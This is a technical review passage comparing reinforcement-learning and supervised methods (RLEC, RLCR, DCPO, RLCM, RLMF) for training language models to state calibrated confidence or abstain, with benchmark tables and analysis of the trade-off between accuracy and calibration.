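Users differ in how much an error harms them, but training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model behaved the same regardless of the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

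When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group of six right answers and two wrong ones gets the same advantages whether the threshold is 10%, with a penalty of 0.11 per error, or 90%, with a penalty of 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division and multiplies all the rewards for a threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, raising b from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1. This scaling keeps high thresholds from dominating the updates and doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to have a positive expected reward.

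Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the requested threshold from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the abstention rates were nearly the same across thresholds.

The division can't be the only obstacle. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on mixed penalties with a version of GRPO that omits the division. The model's abstention rate still varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models. This may be because they used far fewer problems than He and colleagues.

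RLEC works much better on reasoning than on obscure facts. On the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points. A model that got 9% of its answers right at every requested level would fall short by the same amount. The RLEC model abstained more than a model rewarded only for correctness, but the answers it gave were barely more reliable.

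RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy than RLCR with a confidence cut-off at both model sizes. Its overall score, which also counts right answers lost to abstention, was lower with 4 billion parameters (0.153 against 0.173) and higher with 30 billion (0.188 against 0.146). The 30-billion-parameter RLCR model output only multiples of 10% as confidence values, so no cut-off could separate an 81% answer from an 89% one.

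### Several answers with probabilities

RLCR doesn't stop a model from settling on a single answer. If a patient's symptoms fit three diseases, RLCR rewards the model for naming the most likely one with the right confidence and gives it no reason to mention the other two. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score.

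A model also can't game this reward by choosing answers that are less likely to be right. When it gives three answers, each one with probability p of being right adds at most p − p(1 − p)/3 to the reward on average, which always rises with p. When p is near zero, this maximum rises about two thirds as fast as p, while RLCR's incentive to raise p is close to zero.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, and programming. They compared its sets of three answers with three separate samples from a model trained with single-answer RLCR.

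| Task | Right answers per set | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: single-answer RLCR | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis: multi-answer RLCR | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA: single-answer RLCR | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA: multi-answer RLCR | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming: single-answer RLCR | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming: multi-answer RLCR | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

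On diagnosis, the multi-answer model found more of the plausible diseases and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its top answer was right less often, so it is more useful to a doctor listing conditions to test for than to one who wants a single best guess.

The HotpotQA result shows that a model can remain overconfident even when the reward favors calibrated confidence. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three in only 27% of cases. It would have received a higher reward for stating much lower numbers, and the required format allowed any total up to 100%. Puri and colleagues conclude that the model didn't explore enough during training to lose this habit.

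## Whether calibration costs accuracy and carries over to new tasks

Damani and colleagues found that subtracting the Brier score from the reward barely reduced accuracy. But when Ma and colleagues tested the same reward, RLCR, on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% with a correctness reward. They conclude that accuracy and calibration conflict during training and need separate training signals. A developer would probably keep the overconfident model rather than lose seven points of accuracy for better confidence scores.

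### Three tests of one reward

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap is about two questions. Ma and colleagues averaged four attempts per question, and sampling noise alone could give the difference a standard error of up to 6 points. The accuracy loss is smaller on their other benchmarks. The table shows separate results for the correctness-only model with and without a request to state its confidence.

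| Benchmark | Correctness only, no confidence requested | Correctness only, confidence requested | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

When the RLCR model and the correctness-only model both had to give a confidence, the RLCR model was more accurate on three benchmarks and less accurate on two, and its average accuracy was 0.9 points lower. But the correctness-only model had not been trained to give a confidence, and having to do so lowered its accuracy by 3 points. The RLCR model's accuracy was 3.9 points below what the correctness-only model achieved without that requirement.

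Other models in the paper were also less accurate with RLCR. Averaged over the same five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 64.3% with a correctness reward and 59.8% with RLCR, and it scored lower with RLCR on all five. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 14.1% with a correctness reward and 10.6% with RLCR. The paper doesn't say whether the correctness-only models in this comparison had to state a confidence, so the prompt may account for part of these gaps too.

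The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, it got 62.7% right with a correctness reward and 61.8% with RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, it got 65.5% and 65.6%. This is a weak test, because the model already scored 61.1% on HotpotQA before this training, so neither reward improved it much. Their mathematics run with Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, since accuracy rose by about 17 points with either reward.

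Wang and colleagues provide a third test, on a distilled Qwen model that reasons at length. With 32 attempts per question, it scored 47.9% on AIME 2024 after ordinary GRPO and 47.3% after RLCR. Its average across five maths benchmarks was 62.1% after GRPO and 61.0% after RLCR. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 36.0% after GRPO and 17.3% after RLCR. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the RLCR-trained model probably had trouble giving its answers in a usable form.

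Damani and colleagues found a fault of this kind in the maths model they had fine-tuned before RLCR. It often reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 43.8% to 49.8%. Most of the apparent forgetting was a formatting habit from maths training.

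The training set-ups also differ. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ma and colleagues sampled eight and describe the division without mentioning an exception for RLCR. If they kept the division, it could have seriously harmed RLCR on hard problems.

Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, and seven state 10% confidence while one states 20%. A correctness reward gives this group no update. RLCR gives the seven a reward of −0.01 and the eighth −0.04. The eighth response's advantage is about −0.03 before dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and −2.65 after. A correctness reward would give the same −2.65 to the only wrong response in a group of eight. The penalty applies to every token of the eighth response, although its reasoning was no worse than that of the others. Nobody has tested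 whether this explains the losses on AIME, but training RLCR with and without the division would be an easy way to find out.

### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues have a more general explanation. For a single question, let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence that goes with the response. Accuracy is the average of R over the policy's responses, and average confidence, C, is the average of φ. Let g be the score, the direction in which the weights must change to make a response more likely. The two gradients are then

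∇accuracy = E[(R − average R) g] and ∇C = E[(φ − average φ) g].

Calibration error is a loss ℓ that compares C with accuracy and grows with C whenever the model is overconfident. Reducing the loss means moving against ∇C. To compare this direction with the direction that raises accuracy, the proof uses an inner product based on the Fisher information, the same measure of distance that natural policy gradient uses. A negative value means that a small step towards one goal sets back the other. The result is

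−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ).

The expression is negative if the model is overconfident, which makes the first factor positive, and if right responses tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, which makes the covariance positive. A policy can lower its average confidence by producing fewer confident responses, but those responses are more likely to be right. The formula assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each response independently, which a network with shared weights can do only approximately.

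A more serious weakness is that the proof defines the loss as a comparison with the model's accuracy, but treats that accuracy as fixed when taking the gradient. Suppose a model gets half its responses right, with 90% confidence in the right ones and 70% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 points too high. If training moves 10 points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises to 60% and average confidence to 82%. The higher accuracy improves calibration in this case, since the gap shrinks to 22 points.

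This holds in general if the loss is the squared gap (C − accuracy)². When both quantities can change, the inner product becomes

2(C − p) × p(1 − p) × (1 − d),

where p is the accuracy and d is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since d can't exceed 1, the expression is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict appears only when accuracy counts as a fixed target.

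RLCR scores each response separately instead of using average confidence. At a stated confidence q, its Brier term is −(1 − q)² for a right response and −q² for a wrong one, so the term favours right responses when q is above 50% and wrong ones when q is below 50%. An overconfident model mostly states confidence above 50%, where the Brier term and the correctness reward both favour right responses. Once the model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, the Brier term favours wrong responses on those problems. Even then, a right response never earns less in total than a wrong one with the same confidence.

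### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The policy can lower its average stated confidence by writing different solutions or by writing a lower number after the same solution. Only changing the solutions affects accuracy. The correctness reward has no average effect on the number because the number comes after the answer, just as it has none on a hedge after the answer. Any conflict between calibration and accuracy must therefore come from applying the calibration reward to the reasoning.

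Token confidence doesn't offer this second route, because it consists of the same probabilities that determine the answer. If training makes a correct answer more likely, token confidence in that answer rises too. But the proof applies less well here, because it assumes φ is a fixed property of a response, while token confidence changes whenever the weights do.

The conflict also requires confidence to vary between responses. If a model always states 100%, the covariance is zero and so is the conflict, even though the model is as overconfident as it can be.

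### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. GRPO calculates one set of advantages from correctness and another from the quality of the confidence. A mask applies the first set only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the second only to the confidence tokens. Both sets still update the same weights, so the separation isn't complete.

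The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own result. If six of eight responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy is a steadier signal than a single 1 or 0, while the individual result trains the model to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

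The best number to state under this reward isn't always the true probability, because the reward uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. The paper's theorem about DCPO assumes a proper one. Suppose a model gets 60% of its responses to a question right and can't tell which. The targets are 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the model minimizes its average absolute error by always stating 80%, whereas it would minimize squared error by stating 60%.

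DCPO nevertheless averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five maths benchmarks, about the same as the correctness-only model when that model wasn't asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.128, only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139, but its AUROC was higher than RLCR's on MATH-500 (0.861 against 0.782) and on both AIME sets. The next table compares DCPO with versions that lack one of its parts.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
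|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the response's own result | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Target uses only the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Answer and confidence not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Calibration not trained on-policy | 56.3% | 0.223 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |

Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. This is the best evidence that the calibration reward interferes with reasoning. But RLCR doesn't separate the two either, and its ECE is much lower than 0.258, so the unseparated version's poor calibration must come partly from something else, perhaps the absolute error.

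Damani and colleagues take the opposite view, that training for correctness and calibration together may help the model learn to estimate its confidence. They took a model already trained on correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its written analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, this kept accuracy at 62.0% and lowered ECE to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

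They also suggest that the result may be weaker because a correctness-trained model has too little entropy left to be a good starting point. The experiment isn't evidence against DCPO, which trains the confidence alongside the answers from the beginning. A direct comparison would train models with RLCR and DCPO on the same data, using the Brier score and omitting the division in both.

### Repair after training

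Another way to protect accuracy is to leave the trained model unchanged and fit a separate confidence estimator. Ma and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the token log-probabilities of their correctness-only model. The network's average ECE was 0.271 and its AUROC was 0.575. They think this suggests that outcome training had distorted the model's internal representations too badly to repair later.

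Their classifier doesn't support that conclusion, because its input didn't include the internal representations. The failure seems to come from the classifier itself. It did worse than the plain probability of the response, which is calculated from the same kind of data and had an AUROC of 0.749. It was also trained to predict the group's average accuracy, so it wasn't trained to tell right responses from wrong ones to the same question.

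Damani and colleagues' classifiers show that the estimator's capacity matters. On mathematics, a linear probe on the correctness-only model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.65, well below the 7-billion-parameter classifier's 0.78. Outside mathematics, both were close to chance. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA, small classifiers did better when they were given uncertainty analyses written by an RLCR-trained model. The 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without the analyses, apparently because a large enough classifier can find a solution's weak points without them.

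Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used supervised training to repair the model itself, Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. On classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If these probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence would be 0.75.

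They then trained three copies on the same seven tasks, including questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The results are averages over those tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO (learns from preferred and rejected responses) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

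The supervised copy learned open-ended tasks from its own correct solutions, a technique called self-distillation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, self-distillation raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions cut it to 83.1%.

The training objective can explain why supervised training helped so much more than GRPO. If an answer is right with probability p, the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of p. GRPO's reward for the right verdict is highest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues saw the GRPO model's confidence jump near 50% accuracy on trivia questions. But their claim that GRPO degrades confidence doesn't match the averages, since ECE improved and AUROC barely changed.

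They also used the scores to decide when the model should look up a text before answering a trivia question. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up a text for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the possible accuracy gain.

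Rescaling the original scores might have provided some of this control with less effort. More importantly, training and testing used the same seven tasks, so the study does not show whether the repair would carry over to others.

### Rewarding confidence during the reasoning

RLCM, a method from Wang and colleagues, cuts a chain of reasoning off at several points and has the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers at a point measures how promising the reasoning was by then. Instead of asking the model for a number, the method trains a small probe to predict this share from the model's activations.

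The model's reward is +1 or −1 for its final answer, plus one tenth of a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were right, minus its average at the other points. This rewards the model for reasoning in a way that makes the probe's confidence higher at the first group of points than at the others. The model can't earn this reward simply by expressing more confidence, because the probe trains separately against the measured success rates.

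RLCM averaged 61.8% accuracy on the five maths benchmarks, compared with 62.1% for GRPO, and its ECE was 0.091 against GRPO's 0.130. On programming problems, RLCM's ECE was 0.051 against 0.130, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The comparison isn't completely even, since RLCM's probe was trained alongside the model while GRPO's had to be fitted separately.

Most of the benefit seems to come from scoring confidence at several stages of the reasoning. On AIME 2025, ECE was 0.317 with a Brier penalty on the final confidence alone, 0.171 with the same kind of penalty at intermediate points, and 0.123 with RLCM. Accuracy was between 35.0% and 36.6% in all three cases.

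Better probe scores helped when the researchers combined several answers to one question. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, weighting each answer's vote by the probe's confidence in it raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. It raised GRPO's from 71.9% to 72.3% and lowered RLCR's from 68.3% to 67.5%. Users see the probe's score only if the developer displays it. The model's wording also benefited indirectly, as the RLCM model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about as often as it had before training.

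### Matching the model's own consistency

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by researchers at Yale and Google, mainly trains what it calls faithfulness rather than calibration. The model states a confidence for each sentence, and training rewards it for matching that confidence to how consistently it makes the same claim across repeated samples. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia in ten out of ten samples and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful, even though the claim is false.

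The method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict what share of its confidence statements are faithful. Let F be the true share and F′ the prediction. If a response is more faithful than its group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by

1 + [1 − (F′ − F)²].

An accurate self-assessment doubles this part of the advantage. If the true share is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.3, the factor is 1.75 instead of 2. Less faithful responses don't get this boost, so a poor response can't get a higher advantage than a good one just because the model judged it correctly. Other reward terms cover correctness, calibration and format.

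The researchers trained on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and tested on ten datasets. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.54 before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards, and 0.83 after RLMF. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.75 on the training task but did badly on most others. Accuracy was 59% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 57% with RLMF. For Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness was 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.84 with RLMF.

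Greater faithfulness doesn't guarantee that confidence predicts correctness. The paper also reports a Brier score that compares the model's consistency with its accuracy. For Llama, the score was worse with RLMF (0.26) than after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20). For Qwen3-8B, it improved from 0.26 to 0.19.

### What carries over to new questions

Average results on unfamiliar tasks can hide large differences between them. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model states between 85% and 100% confidence on everything, so it looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it happens to get about 90% of the questions right. A good AUROC is harder to get by coincidence. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.71 after RLCR and 0.62 after correctness training, so some of what the model learns from RLCR seems to carry over.

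Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model learns when it trains to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to estimate its chance of success before answering, and it answered without written reasoning. Since the options were fixed, the researchers could calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency was

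1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, accuracy is only 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After supervised training, their confidence estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. The difference between these figures somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers read the first estimates from the models' text and the second from a probe.

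The trained estimates tracked accuracy more closely in some subjects and consistency more closely in others. For one Qwen model trained and tested on arithmetic, the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. For the same model trained and tested on medicine, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. On many medical questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, its estimate was far too high.

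Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Their arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from separate fields such as ophthalmology. When models were trained on arithmetic, their estimates tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the estimates tracked consistency more closely on questions less similar to the training set. They also began to track consistency earlier in training.

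A model can learn from examples that it is bad at long division, but it can't learn from those examples whether it knows ophthalmology. It can still detect how strongly it favours one option on any question. That is useful because models are usually more consistent when they are right, and even in medicine the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.81. The model can't detect an error this way if it makes the same error every time. Faithfulness training may carry over so well because it mainly teaches the model to report its consistency, which it can detect on any question.

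Confidence estimates that follow the consistency of a model's answers could be a particular problem after outcome training, which makes answers agree more often even on questions the model gets wrong. The estimates would then rise on those questions too. Yax and colleagues didn't test this, because they kept the models' answers fixed while training the estimates. Models that reason before answering may also find mistakes that the models in their study had no chance to notice.
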